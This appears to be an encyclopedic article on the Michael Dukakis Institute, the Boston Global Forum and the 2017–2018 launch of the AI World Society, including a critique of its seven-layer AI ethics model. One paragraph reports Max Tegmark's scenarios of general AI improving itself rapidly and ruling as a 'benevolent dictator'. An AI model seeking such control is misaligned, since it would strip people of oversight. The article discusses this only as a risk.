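# The Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation and the Launch of the AI World Society

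## The institute and its relation to the Boston Global Forum

The Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation (MDI) is a small non-profit in Boston that works on leadership training, cybersecurity and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). It grew out of the Boston Global Forum (BGF), a think tank that Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts, co-founded in 2012. In November 2017 the institute's leaders announced the AI World Society (AIWS), an initiative to write ethical principles, standards and model rules for AI.

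The institute and the Forum share founders, a group of professors and much of their web space. Most of the surviving accounts come from the two organizations themselves. These accounts agree on the main dates but are much less clear about which organization was responsible for what.

### Dukakis and Nguyen

Michael Dukakis was governor of Massachusetts from 1975 to 1979 and again from 1983 to 1991, longer than anyone else has held the office. A lawyer from Brookline, he entered the state legislature in 1963. He lost the governorship to Edward King in the 1978 Democratic primary and regained it after beating King in 1982. In 1988 he won the Democratic nomination for president but lost the election to George H. W. Bush. After leaving office he taught. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Governor Michael Dukakis* lists posts at Northeastern University and UCLA, whereas a press release from the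 Boston Global Forum (2015) calls him a Distinguished Professor at Harvard, where he earned his law degree. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to read the organizations' descriptions of themselves with some care.

The institute is separate from Northeastern University's Dukakis Center. According to its *History*, the center dates from 1999, took the names of Kitty and Michael Dukakis in 2008, and researches housing, transport and local government finance.

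Nguyen Anh Tuan, whose name often appears in American press releases as Tuan Nguyen, is director of the institute and chief executive of the Forum. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Nguyen Anh Tuan*, he founded VietNet, the first internet provider in Vietnam to use TCP/IP (the internet's standard protocols), and then VietNamNet, a leading online newspaper, which he headed from 1997 to 2011. He came to the Harvard Kennedy School in 2007 as a Shorenstein Fellow to study electronic media in Vietnam, and he sat on an advisory board of Harvard Business School from 2008 to 2016. *Nguyen Anh Tuan*, a page from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, describes the same career in nearly the same words. The page is decent evidence that the center gave him a seat on a steering committee, but because the wording is so similar, it is rather weak evidence that anyone there checked the rest.

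### The Forum before the institute

Dukakis and Nguyen founded the Forum with two Harvard professors, Thomas Patterson of the Kennedy School, who works on government and the press, and John Quelch of the Business School. The Japanese politician Yasuhide Nakayama dates the founding to 12 December 2012 in *Nguyen Anh Tuan* (2026), an admiring profile he wrote for the Forum. The transcript in the Boston Global Forum's *BGF’s First Distinguished Lecture With Chairman Michael Dukakis* (2013) supports that date, since it records a lecture Dukakis gave at MIT on 12 December 2013 for the Forum's first anniversary.

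The Forum's stated mission was to bring academics, practitioners, journalists and promising young leaders together in public to seek "peaceful solutions to the most contentious issues of our times", in the words of the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Gov. Michael Dukakis and Tuan Nguyen Launch Artificial Intelligence World Society (AIWS)*. According to the Boston Global Forum's *About*, an advisory Board of Thinkers helps choose one topic a year, members and outside contributors send in ideas, and the board then proposes solutions. Discussion takes place online and at venues on or near the Harvard campus. An editorial board of media and public relations professionals also helps choose the topic and handles publicity.

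The topic for 2013 was worker safety, after the collapse of a factory building in Bangladesh. That August, Quelch recalled in the Boston Global Forum's *Working to make Worker Safety a Headline* (2013) that Dukakis had suggested a single yearly issue so that the Forum would not spread itself too thin. Quelch added that the Forum would have to show "an impact beyond merely being a talking shop". Two years later the Forum credited itself with a "prominent role" in improving working conditions in Asian manufacturing. Its press release named no factory, company or law that had changed as a result, so the claim is difficult to assess. In 2014 the Forum moved on to a framework for peace and security in the Pacific, on which Dukakis worked with the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye.

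The Forum's topic for 2015 was cybersecurity, and this was the first time it attempted to write rules for a technology. That September, Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) published a draft of *The Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC)*, which Nguyen had conceived. The code lists separate duties for ordinary internet users, policymakers, IT engineers, businesses, and educators and other influential people. Under the code, users should assess whether information is reliable before accepting it. Engineers should not write viruses or deliberately leave security gaps, and should report any gaps they find. Businesses should not invest in products that work against a free and open internet, and policymakers should "not engage at any level in cyber spying", whoever the target is.

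Some of the draft's rules are ordinary good manners, but no major power was likely to accept others, especially the ban on spying. The draft does not define its vaguer terms, such as criticizing "unfairly", and has no procedure for complaints or penalties. It encourages good conduct through education and prizes, and asks educators and institutions to create honors for people who make cyberspace safer.

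The Forum took up that last suggestion at once. It declared 12 December, its own anniversary, to be Global Cybersecurity Day, and held the first one in 2015 with simultaneous events at Harvard and in Tokyo, Bonn, Nha Trang and other cities under the slogan "A Clean and Pure Internet". It gave awards to the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. These awards show that the Forum could get the attention of governments, but they are poor evidence that governments accepted its code. The Boston Global Forum's *Remarks by Governor Michael Dukakis honoring Chancellor Merkel* records that the German consul general in Boston, when he passed on Merkel's thanks, spoke about peace and Europe's migration problem. Vietnam's prime minister, Nguyen Tan Dung, did praise the code itself, in a statement that the Forum quoted in its press release. The press coverage included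 *The initiators of Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security*, an article in VietNamNet, the newspaper that Nguyen Anh Tuan had founded.

*Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC) version 2.0* had nine authors, including Dukakis, Nguyen, Nazli Choucri and John Savage. Neither Choucri nor Savage was a named author on the first draft. Five of the nine later sat on the institute's first board, so the group that would lead the institute had largely formed around the cybersecurity work.

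### Two beginnings

The institute recognizes two starting dates. The first is 23 September 2015, when it "began informally" with a lecture Dukakis gave at his home in Brookline to the first Michael Dukakis Leadership Fellows, according to its *History and Mission*.

The fellowship was then a Forum program, and the Forum paid for it in full. A Forum committee chose the fellows for a year of work on conflict in the Pacific, cyber warfare, terrorism and other threats to peace. The Boston Global Forum (2015) announced four fellows in July, and there were five by the time they came to Boston, including Bill Ottman, who ran the social network Minds.com, and the Afghan software entrepreneur Roya Mahboob. The Boston Global Forum's *Michael Dukakis Leadership Fellows to start their action plan* (2015) records that Nguyen, the program's director, took them to the lecture. The fellows were also invited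 to help with later versions of the draft cybersecurity code, which has the same date as the lecture.

The official launch was on 9 September 2017 at Harvard's Loeb House. It also coincided with a Forum event, as the Boston Global Forum (2017) had announced a World Reconciliation Day program in the same building that morning, with opening remarks by Dukakis and a lecture by Patterson. Shortly afterwards, Nguyen, in *Trump’s Tweets fuel North Korean tensions*, credited a Harvard symposium for that occasion to both the Forum and the institute. The institute is not part of Harvard, although the setting and the number of Harvard professors involved can give that impression.

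The institute's first board, called the Board of Leaders, had six members. Dukakis was chairman and Nguyen was director. The other four were Patterson, Choucri (a political scientist at MIT), Savage (a computer scientist at Brown University) and David Silbersweig of Harvard Medical School. Quelch was the only one of the Forum's four founders not on the board.

The mission statement that the institute adopted at the launch sets out two aims. The first is to "develop leaders in technology and science while providing an ethical framework" for future innovators, who are to create a secure world based on shared human values. This is essentially the fellowship on a larger scale, and one phrase, about enriching leadership capability in the interest of peace and security, matches the Forum's description of the fellowship almost word for word. The second aim is to produce ideas, solutions and initiatives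 for global problems in cybersecurity and AI. The Forum had already been doing this kind of work with its cybersecurity code, and the mission statement adds AI.

It is a little unclear when AI became part of the institute's plan. According to the AIWS announcement, the institute was "born in 2015" with a special focus on cybersecurity and AI, but according to the institute's own history, the mission dates from September 2017. The later date seems more likely, because the fellowship announcement of July 2015 includes cyber warfare among its themes but not AI, and the code from September 2015 is entirely about conduct on the internet.

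### Which body is in charge

After 2017 the same two men led both organizations. Dukakis chaired both, and Nguyen signed *Apply the Ethical Code of Conduct for Cyber Space Is Needed Now*, an article on the Equifax data breach, with his titles from both. Dukakis has since stepped back somewhat. In the updated text of the Boston Global Forum's *Michael S. Dukakis* (2013), he is still chairman of the Forum but "Chairman Emeritus" of the institute. Patterson, Choucri and Silbersweig appear at events that the two bodies host jointly, such as a discussion at the Greek consulate in the Boston Global Forum's *Roundtable Discussion for a Framework at the Greek Consulate General* (2019). The "About" page on the institute's site is mostly about the Forum, and the Forum hosts the institute's magazine, *Shaping Futures*, on its own site.

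The sources disagree about who owns AIWS. The launch announcement calls the Forum "the AIWS Umbrella Organization" and the institute an "offshoot" of the Forum. The 2018 report on the seven-layer model, a scheme for governing AI that the magazine also carried, reportedly describes the institute as the body that conceived AIWS and the Forum as a partner.

The two versions are fairly easy to reconcile, because the announcement names Dukakis and Nguyen as the founders of AIWS, and they ran both organizations and could credit the initiative to either one. More evidence supports the umbrella version, however. The Forum was five years old by then and had paid for the fellowship from which the institute grew, and the institute's own biography of Dukakis includes AIWS among the things he helped create to promote the Forum's work. The institute also does not seem to have been legally incorporated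 yet.

### Legal form and money

The institute is now a separate legal entity. Siviq, a website that republishes the tax data of American non-profits, has the 2024 return of Michael Dukakis Institute Inc, a Massachusetts corporation with 501(c)(3) status, the tax exemption for charities. The return repeats the 2017 mission word for word but lists the year of formation as 2018, which is after both the launch at Loeb House and the announcement of AIWS.

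The corporation's board had three voting members in 2024: Dukakis as president, Nguyen as treasurer and Patterson as a director. All three are founders of the Forum, and the institute reported that none of them counted as independent under the tax rules. It also reported no employees, no outside audit and no conflict-of-interest policy. Nguyen received $26,000 for an average of 20 hours a week. The other two worked about two hours a week without pay.

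The institute reported on its tax form that it had no related organization, which means roughly that no other body controls it, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same people. This is hard to reconcile with everything above unless the Forum is not separately incorporated or its board differs enough from the institute's. The Forum describes itself as a non-profit, but a tax return under its own name is hard to find, and its legal form is unclear.

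The activities listed in the return suggest a close practical tie between the institute and the Forum. The institute claimed as its own work a Harvard conference to honor the French president, Emmanuel Macron, with the World Leader for Peace and Security award, but Nakayama, in his profile for the Forum, describes the award as the Forum's. The institute's corporation appears to pay for at least some events that the public sees as the Forum's, much as the Forum once paid for the fellowship.

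The institute's budget is small. In 2024 it took in $232,616, nearly all of it in donations, and spent $104,879, about half of that on conferences and travel. Its income is also irregular. It received between $129,000 and $140,000 in donations each year from 2020 to 2022, but Cause IQ's *Michael Dukakis Institute* lists its total revenue for 2023 as one dollar of interest, against expenses of $91,821. An organization of this size can hold meetings and publish papers, but it could hardly pay for a research staff, let alone for testing AI systems against a standard.

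The donors' identities are mostly not public. The return does not name them, but its public support calculation shows that large gifts made up at least a third of donations since 2020. Cause IQ identifies one donor, the Planet Heritage Foundation, which gave $35,000 for a purpose that is not on record. The foundation's president is Addison Fischer, according to GrantExec's *Planet Heritage Foundation Inc*, and in 2023 it gave $50,000 to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The Michael Dukakis Institute (2020) had announced that center as its own new project under the technology lawyer Marc Rotenberg, so the earlier $35,000 grant may have been for Rotenberg's work rather than for AIWS.

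## The launch of the AI World Society, November 2017 to April 2018

### The founding announcement

AIWS grew out of a 2017 meeting at Dukakis's home, as Weldon (2025) noted in *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance, Finance, Banking*, citing a book foreword by Dukakis. The Michael Dukakis Institute announced the launch on 22 November in a notice of three short paragraphs. AIWS aimed to minimize AI's harm to people and to use AI's benefits to "reform and renovate the social political system" of every country.

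A fuller press release followed within three weeks. It appears in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *News and Events* between the first notice and the reports on Global Cybersecurity Day (12 December). Dukakis and Nguyen gave AIWS the mission of fostering the ethical development and use of AI for all humanity. Their two "overarching objectives" were to minimize AI's potential for harm and to promote uses of AI that benefit society.

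Nguyen said a few months later that AIWS was "not an organization but rather a set of ideas", and an open project that scholars, officials, businesspeople, artists and students could join. A research team in Greater Boston managed the work.

The press release on the Michael Dukakis Institute's website is a slightly revised version of the original. It refers to Global Cybersecurity Day 2017 as a future event, but it also cites *The Future Computed*, a free Microsoft e-book published in January 2018. The Boston Global Forum's *President Vaira Vike-Freiberga Gives Inspiring Speech at ASU's Honors College* includes a post from the week of the book's publication, shortly before that month's World Economic Forum. The revision must therefore have been made at least a month after the press release first appeared. The Boston Global Forum (2018) kept a copy that lacks both the Microsoft sentence and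 the paragraph on the two objectives, so both are probably later additions. The revision changes little of substance, since the notice of 22 November already stated the same two aims in other words.

The press release lists eight "key initiatives", which are of three rather different kinds:

- Rules for AI: an ethical framework; standards, norms and regulations; and models for management and governance.
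- Services that use AI: public services and new models for global education.
- Politics with the help of AI: new solutions, "including political solutions"; models to judge international conflicts; and ways to foster a sense of global citizenship.

The first three initiatives were fairly conventional, since many other groups were trying to write rules for AI in 2017, but the last three were not. Dukakis and Nguyen did not explain what evidence a model would use to judge an international conflict, or why the losing side would accept its judgment. A system with that much influence would also be among the first that the ethical framework would have to cover, and the framework did not exist yet.

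In the press release, Dukakis also suggested that AI might one day play a role in more honest and accountable government, "unfettered by the influence of wealthy donors who steer political decisions". Somebody has to pay to build and train an AI system, even though it needs no campaign money, and the owner of one that advises governments could also steer decisions, perhaps less visibly than a donor can.

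Dukakis does not seem to have wanted AI to replace politicians. In an August 2018 interview, which the institute republished as *Governor Michael Dukakis global accord needed on use of AI by governments*, he said that AI could make government more efficient but that too many decisions involve "values, ethics and morality" to leave them to machines. He also laughed at the idea of teaching AI to be ethical. This is a little surprising, since the initiative he co-founded had just published ethical requirements for AI systems, though a system could perhaps follow them without any moral understanding.

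### From December to March

Nguyen presented AIWS to about 40 delegates at the third Global Cybersecurity Day, on 12 December 2017 at Harvard's Loeb House. Most of the program was about defending countries against cyberattacks. The Boston Global Forum and the institute gave an award to Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia. The advance notice called the prize the World Leader in Cybersecurity Award. The Forum's report afterwards called Ilves "World Leader in Artificial Intelligence and International Cybersecurity", although his speech was about how Estonia gives every resident a secure digital identity and keeps government data on separate but connected servers.

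In his lecture that day, Joseph Nye gave advice that was awkward for an initiative hoping to write norms for the whole world. He concluded that it is more plausible for two states with very different views to settle something concrete and then bring in others than to start with a large global agreement. Nye recalled that countries took about two decades to develop norms for nuclear weapons. Multilateral talks on cyberattacks had failed to reach consensus in 2017, whereas a 2015 agreement between the United States and China had noticeably reduced the theft of commercial secrets.

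The first AIWS roundtable took place on the same day. According to the Boston Global Forum's *SpaceX Launches First Broadband Internet Satellites*, Ilves joined a discussion with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technology. Tegmark argued that people had learned to manage fire and cars by making mistakes, but that AI would become too powerful for this method. He wanted governments to fund research on how to make machines understand and keep human goals, AI's wealth to be shared widely, and AI weapons to carry the same stigma as biological ones. He considered slowing AI down unrealistic and undesirable.

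The press release had promised monthly roundtables with scholars and "notables" from Harvard, MIT, Google, Intel and elsewhere. The December discussion is the only one on record before the April conference. The next event under the name seems to have been in January 2019. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Roundtable discussed on AIWS and honored Nguyen Anh Tuan* describes a roundtable held by the Forum and Vietnam's national television network, which also celebrated Nguyen as the network's person of the year. Smaller meetings may have gone unreported, but the Forum published posts on nearly everything else it did in these months, and even on outside news such as a SpaceX launch, so a monthly series is unlikely to have taken place without being mentioned.

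The priority for 2018 was an ethical framework with norms and standards for AI, which the institute planned to announce in April. By about the end of February, the framework had become a seven-layer model, with ethics as just one layer.

The Boston Global Forum also published a long list of organizations whose scholars and "thought leaders" it expected to contribute. Besides MIT, Harvard and Google, the list included several Vietnamese bodies, among them a traditional theatre and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police in a one-party state. The Forum wrote in March, in *President Ilves Calls for a Global Cyber Alliance*, that AI could help "identify dictators and raise the alarm sooner". It did not explain how including the ministry fitted with that aim. The list covers only expected contributors and is not evidence that any of these bodies had endorsed AIWS.

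The most prominent partner was the World Leadership Alliance – Club de Madrid, an association of more than 100 former presidents and prime ministers of democratic countries. Its president, Vaira Vike-Freiberga, had been president of Latvia from 1999 to 2007 and already sat on the Forum's advisory board. Nguyen presented her with a certificate of honor on 28 January 2018. About a month later he spoke at a Club de Madrid roundtable in San Francisco, with former Canadian prime ministers Jean Chrétien and Kim Campbell among the participants. It was part of Next Generation Democracy, the club's program on how democracies can better meet their citizens' needs. According to a press release from the Boston Global Forum (2018), Nguyen urged the delegates and the leaders of the big technology companies to build next-generation democracy on AIWS's ethical principles, which were not due for publication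 until April.

The partnership was real, but it is unclear how much the club contributed at this stage. The Boston Global Forum's *A Valuable Partnership for the Future* (2018) calls the club a "valuable partner in creating and building" AIWS, and the April report names Vike-Freiberga as co-chair of its activities and conferences. Both descriptions come from the Boston side, and she is not among the report's eight authors. The evidence is better for later years. The Club de Madrid's *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance*, a press note for an event planned for April 2020, names the Forum as the club's partner, and the Boston Global Forum's *Club de Madrid joins BGF and MDI in building AIWS* (2021) announced a five-year collaboration.

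### The conference of 25 April 2018

AIWS presented its model at the BGF-G7 Summit Conference, a half-day meeting at the Harvard Faculty Club. Despite its misleading name, the conference is not part of the G7's own program. The Forum organizes it every year and sends its proposals to the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. Even one of the guests seems to have been confused about the connection. *Artificial Intelligence Summit in Boston Highlights Opposing Views of New Technology* (Blackwood, 2018) describes the conference as "a smaller offshoot" of the G7 summit.

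Jonathan Blackwood, who edited a trade magazine for technology managers, attended as a press guest. His article appears to be the only eyewitness account from outside the two organizations. The table compares the Boston Global Forum's agenda with the evidence for what happened.

| Time | Planned item | Evidence that it took place |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Opening remarks by Dukakis | Blackwood quotes Dukakis at the event |
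| 8:40 | David Alward, consul general of Canada, on the coming G7 summit | Alward attended, but only the agenda mentions the talk |
| 9:00 | Dukakis announces a standards committee and presents the report for the G7 | Posts by the Boston Global Forum and the Michael Dukakis Institute record the presentation |
| 9:05 | Vike-Freiberga on ethical frameworks, by video | The Boston Global Forum posted the speech |
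| 9:15 | Tegmark and John Savage on ethical frameworks | Blackwood describes both talks |
| 9:35 | Walter Langelaar on SAM, an "AI politician" | Agenda only |
| 10:00 | David Silbersweig and Ramu Damodaran, a UN official, on the seven-layer model | Agenda only |
| 10:30 | Discussion | Blackwood comments on the politicians' remarks, without giving a time |
| 11:30 | Award to Angel Gurria, with a speech by video | The Boston Global Forum recorded the award |

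The agenda also lists 33 "speakers and discussants", but this is not a reliable record of who attended. It includes Gurria and Vike-Freiberga, whose speeches were on video, and Blackwood himself.

Blackwood was most interested in the disagreement between Savage and Tegmark. Savage, who called himself neither a utopian nor a dystopian, argued that neural networks have built-in limits. Simple networks can learn impressively well when people adjust the weights between their artificial neurons. But Savage cited a theorem that, for some functions, a network with a fixed number of layers needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the size of the input, so it quickly becomes too large to build. He saw the practical question as which systems people should choose to build, for example whether to put AI in charge of weapons.

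At least in Blackwood's summary, this argument proves less than it seems to. Engineers can add layers to a network, and human brains also have a limited number of neurons. The theorem does not show that human intelligence depends on the functions that are out of reach.

Tegmark took seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every task. He argued that such AI could take over AI research and improve itself far faster than human researchers could, so people should work out in advance what might go wrong. He also described several possible futures, including one where people keep a powerful AI locked up as a tool and one where it rules as a benevolent dictator.

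The politicians impressed Blackwood much less. He heard them agree that somebody should act, learn more and create rules, but heard little about what the rules should be. This verdict is rather harsh, since the purpose of the conference was to present a set of rules, and Blackwood admitted that the politics of AI was not his usual subject. Still, he never mentions AIWS or the seven-layer model, so neither seems to have made much of an impression on him, even though the model had its own slot on the agenda.

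Langelaar, an artist and media researcher in New Zealand, had co-created SAM, a program that talked with voters and was supposed to turn their opinions into a policy platform. The Boston Global Forum's *Walter Langelaar to Speak at BGF-G7 Summit Conference* (2018) reported that SAM's creators hoped to have it ready to run in the 2020 general election. There is no account of what Langelaar told the conference. The institute made him a fellow for 2018–2019.

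The conference ended with the first World Leader in AIWS Award. The Forum had asked the public for nominations in February and was still promising two "World Leaders in AI" in late March. The only recipient was Angel Gurria, secretary-general of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries on economic policy. Emilio Rabasa, the Mexican consul general in Boston, accepted the award for him. *OECD Secretary-General Angel Gurria to be First World Leader in AI World* (Boston Global Forum, 2018) lists among the reasons an OECD conference on AI policy in October 2017 and Gurria's plan to work with Germany and other G20 countries on the digitization of industry. Both were sensible steps for an international organization, but neither had yet produced rules for AI.

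### The report and the G7

Dukakis submitted the report to the G7 by handing it to Alward, because Canada was hosting that year's summit in Charlevoix, Quebec. The agenda allowed five minutes for this and for announcing the new committee. In the two previous years, the Forum had sent cybersecurity proposals to the G7, which it named the Ise-Shima Norms and the Taormina Plan after the summit sites. Despite their names, these were the Forum's own recommendations, not G7 agreements. The Boston Global Forum's *The 2018 BGF-G7 Summit Conference* (2018) lists them as "past accomplishments" but gives no example of a government that adopted them.

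A consul general can pass a document on to the government, but there were more direct routes to the G7. *G7 Democratization* (Kirton, 2018) describes how the Think Seven, a group that advises the G7, delivered 17 recommendations to the leaders' personal representatives and discussed them at the representatives' last pre-summit meeting on 23 May. There is no record of anything comparable for the Forum's report, and it is unclear whether Alward sent it to Ottawa.

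The request was very ambitious. *The AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* (Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues, 2018) called on all G7 leaders to sign an agreement on the "Ethical Development and Deployment of AI". The agreement would have banned the development of autonomous AI weapons and required countries to develop AI only for peaceful purposes. The United States was unlikely to accept this. The Forum had reported in March that Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI, and Derek Reveron, who co-wrote the report, taught at the US Naval War College. The report conceded that its model as a whole was "aspirational and even idealistic".

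At the summit on 8 and 9 June, the leaders adopted the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence. They committed to promoting "human-centric" AI and its commercial adoption, and to supporting research, job training and privacy. For digital security, they encouraged industry-led initiatives such as voluntary codes of conduct. The statement neither bans autonomous weapons nor limits AI to peaceful uses, so the leaders did not adopt the Forum's main request.

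There is no documented influence on the rest of the statement either. "Human-centric" resembles the report's demand that AI be "people-centric", but such language was common at the time. In late March, about four weeks before Dukakis handed over the report, the G7's innovation ministers had also agreed in Montreal on a statement about human-centric AI. In the interview that August, Dukakis was still calling for a global accord on how governments use AI.

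## The seven-layer model and the idea of AI-Government

The report that Dukakis handed to the Canadian consul general in April 2018 is a few pages long. Dukakis and colleagues wrote it to align AI development with the Club de Madrid's Next Generation Democracy program. Their model is a set of norms and best practices for developing, managing and using AI. Five of the eight authors (Dukakis, Nguyen, Choucri, Patterson and Silbersweig) sat on the institute's board. The others were Derek Reveron, Alex Jones and Allan Cytryn, who represented the institute in New York. In October, *AI World Society and AI-Government* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) lightly revised the model for a symposium in St. Petersburg. John Savage, the board's computer scientist, joined as an author for this version.

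The seven-layer model assumes that people are ultimately accountable for developing and using AI, and that they must preserve this accountability. It therefore requires AI's reasoning and decisions to be transparent, so that systems can be audited and their uses validated. This reasoning is sound, because nobody can hold a company to account for what its system did without finding out what the system did and why. But accountability also requires deciding beforehand who is responsible, which the model does not do. If an audit establishes that a car's software ignored a stop sign, the model does not specify whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the owner answers for it.

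### The draft and the final list

The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Seven Layers of AI Ethics* contains a pre-conference draft of the model. The table compares this draft with the final version.

| Layer | Draft | Report of April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charter and concepts | Charter and principles |
| 2 | Ethical frameworks, criteria and principles | Ethical frameworks |
| 3 | Technical management, data governance, accountability of algorithms, standards, management of IT experts | Standards for AI resources and development |
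| 4 | Law and legislation | Laws and legislation |
| 5 | Policy, regulation, conventions and norms | International policies, conventions and norms |
| 6 | Public services: transportation, health care, education, justice | Public services and policymaking |
| 7 | Applications and services | Business applications for all of society |

Layer 6 changed the most. The draft lists services such as schools and courts, whereas the final text is mostly about helping political leaders make decisions. Layer 5 also became purely international, which left domestic regulation to layer 4.

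The draft's format, with an "application layer" as its seventh layer, closely resembles the OSI model, a standard description of computer networks. Nguyen had founded an internet provider, so the resemblance may well be deliberate. But the AIWS layers are defined much more loosely than the OSI layers, each of which does a specific job for the layer above it. Some AIWS layers do little more than name a topic.

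### What each layer requires

Layer 1 is a charter for an AI "society", which consists of every object with the characteristics of AI. Each of these objects is an AI Citizen, so the term covers a chatbot or a car as much as a robot. The authors argue that AI Citizens need rules just as the human members of a society do, and that people must manage and supervise them. There are four rules:

- An AI Citizen cannot threaten or put at risk the health, safety, dignity or freedom of any human.
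- It cannot violate the law or social norms of the society where it operates.
- Its design and performance must be transparent enough to expose its behavior, and to ensure that it will not endanger humans or other AI Citizens or violate laws and norms.
- It must meet basic standards of auditability and undergo regular audits.

These rules can conflict. A face recognition system that helps the police arrest dissidents may obey the local law and still threaten people's freedom, and there is no explanation of which rule takes priority. The rule protecting other AI Citizens is also odd, because a security program that disables a hostile AI program would seem to break it.

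Layer 2 requires AI Citizens to behave ethically by normal human standards and to follow the ethics codes of the United Nations and of UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture. It sets five tests for an AI Citizen: it must be honest, open and transparent in its behavior; be "people-centric"; respect human dignity, privacy and the natural environment; promote tolerance; and serve only individuals, groups and governments "that are themselves ethical". The layer was also meant to borrow from the best practices of organizations such as IBM and the MIT Media Lab.

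The relevant UN or UNESCO codes were not specified, and UNESCO had no code for AI at the time. UNESCO (2021) adopted its recommendation on AI ethics more than three years later. A developer who wanted to comply in 2018 would have had to guess which documents to read.

Layer 3 is about the people who make AI. A committee was to write the AIWS Standards, including the requirements for an AI Citizen, and to explain the dangers of AI to governments, companies and universities. The standards would cover data governance, development and the responsibilities of everyone involved in creating AI. Under this layer, these governments, companies and universities are "ultimately responsible for achieving ethical AI". That is more specific than anything in the charter, but it makes so many parties responsible that it would hardly settle who is responsible in a particular case.

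Layer 4 is for politicians. AIWS would advise them on how to turn the charter, the ethics and the standards into law, which is the model's clearest example of one layer building on others. The advice was meant to be timely as well as good, out of concern that AI would advance faster than the rules for it. The model does not include a draft law. The goal stated in April was that AI is "never used for malicious purposes", which no law can guarantee. The October wording softened this to use for "humane purposes".

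Layer 5 would carry AIWS's ethics, standards and legislative proposals into treaties and other international agreements. The paper argues that this needs a global consensus, because even one state that uses AI maliciously could pose a serious threat. The most concrete proposal was the G7 agreement, which would ban developing autonomous AI weapons as well as using them. The proposal did not define such weapons. Some missile defenses already select and fire at targets by themselves, because people react too slowly, and it is unclear whether the ban would cover them. The demand that countries develop AI only for peaceful purposes goes further, since it would also rule out military software unrelated to firing weapons, such as a program that schedules tank repairs.

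The proposal also does not quite match the argument for it. If one irresponsible state is an unacceptable threat, an agreement among seven allies, without Russia or China, does not remove it. The agreement could still be a first step, and the proposal also called for a UN "AI Peace Treaty" similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention and a joint pledge by AI experts not to work on AI weapons. Inspectors can visit factories under the chemical convention, but inspecting AI would be much harder because software is easy to copy and hide, and the program that steers a delivery drone can also steer an armed one.

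The first five layers cover the rules that people make for AI. In layer 6, AI helps political leaders by giving them evaluations, data and suggestions on social and political problems. According to the model, AI cannot perform the functions of leadership itself. The April version also said that AI's help would ensure that everyone makes "the best decisions possible", but the October version leaves this out.

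Layer 7 covers what companies sell to the public, including driverless vehicles and home assistants such as Alexa. AIWS would work with the private sector on best practices, so that AI stays benevolent and "free from risks of misuse, error, or loss of control". No technology is free from the risk of error, and the report includes none of the best practices.

### A driverless car under the model

Suppose a manufacturer wants to put a driverless car on the road and follow the model in full. Under the charter, the car is an AI Citizen. Taken literally, the rule against putting anyone's safety at risk would keep the car off public roads, because every car there puts somebody at some risk. Engineers need a threshold, such as fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have. The rule about laws and norms is easier to use, except when they conflict, as when the speed limit is 55 and everyone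 else is driving 65. The rules on transparency and audits are the most useful. The manufacturer can install a recorder that stores what the sensors detected and what the software did, and let an outside auditor read it. But the model does not specify who the auditor would be or how much transparency is enough.

The ethics layer adds a usable instruction about privacy, which the company can follow by blurring or deleting the car's footage of people on the sidewalk. The condition about ethical users is unworkable here because a taxi company cannot examine its passengers' morals, and it is not obvious that it should refuse a bad person an ordinary ride.

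The standards layer could set numbers for much of this, such as how long to keep the footage or how many test miles to drive, but in April 2018 the committee had not yet written them. Legislators would decide who may license the car and who pays after a crash. Victims would probably care about this more than anything else in the model, but legislators get only an offer of advice. International rules would help a manufacturer that sells the same car in several countries, although the clause on peaceful purposes might stop an army from using the car to carry supplies.

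Under layer 6, a city could have AI analyze its traffic data before the council decides where to allow driverless cars. Layer 7 would add the industry's best practices, which the manufacturer might well follow without AIWS. Together, the seven layers give the manufacturer about four instructions it can carry out: obey local law, record what the car does, submit to audits and protect privacy. The rest of the model consists of aims and work for others to do later.

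### Whom the rules bind

The seven-layer model holds people accountable for AI, yet the charter is addressed to machines. Human societies make rules for members who can understand them and suffer the consequences of breaking them, and a car can do neither. On a charitable reading, "AI Citizen" is just a convenient name, and a rule that the car cannot endanger anyone means the manufacturer must build it safely. This reading works quite well for rules on transparency and audits, which are matters of design. But then the charter should identify the person who answers for a violation, and calling the machine a citizen makes this easier to forget.

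The institute and the Forum do not seem to have settled on the charitable reading themselves. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Preparing AIWS Standard for AI citizens* sets out initial standards that give AI Citizens a humanoid body, five senses, an identification number, no internal organs, and the ability to smile, cry and display love. These were early ideas, but they are incompatible with a definition that covers any object with AI, since neither a driverless car nor Alexa has a humanoid body. The institute's later *When a Nation Restricts a Model* emphasizes "the responsibility and judgment of the humans behind it", which fits the original premise much better.

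A different problem with the condition that users must be "themselves ethical" is that there is no test for it. Almost every company and government considers itself ethical, so the condition excludes almost nobody if users judge themselves. If AIWS judges them instead, a small non-profit in Boston has to rule on the morals of states. The phrase remained unchanged in October.

The layers also have no means of enforcement. The committee's tasks included auditing decisions in the creation of AI, but it had no power to enter a company or see its code, and there was no penalty for failing an audit. The nearest thing to an enforcer is an "AIWS International Court", which appears in a list of future applications with AIWS Healthcare and AIWS Public Transportation. There is no description of who would sit on this court or why anyone would obey it.

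Dukakis and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They admitted that the model was idealistic and offered it only as a baseline for guiding the development of AI. This is a fair answer to the complaint about enforcement. Many technical standards have no enforcement body and work because buyers insist on them or lawmakers copy them into law, which is roughly the purpose of layer 4. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about vagueness, because a baseline is useful only if people can tell whether a system is above or below it, and most of the model does not allow this. The planned standards might have helped, and Dukakis and colleagues intended to complete all seven layers by February 2020.

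### AI-Government

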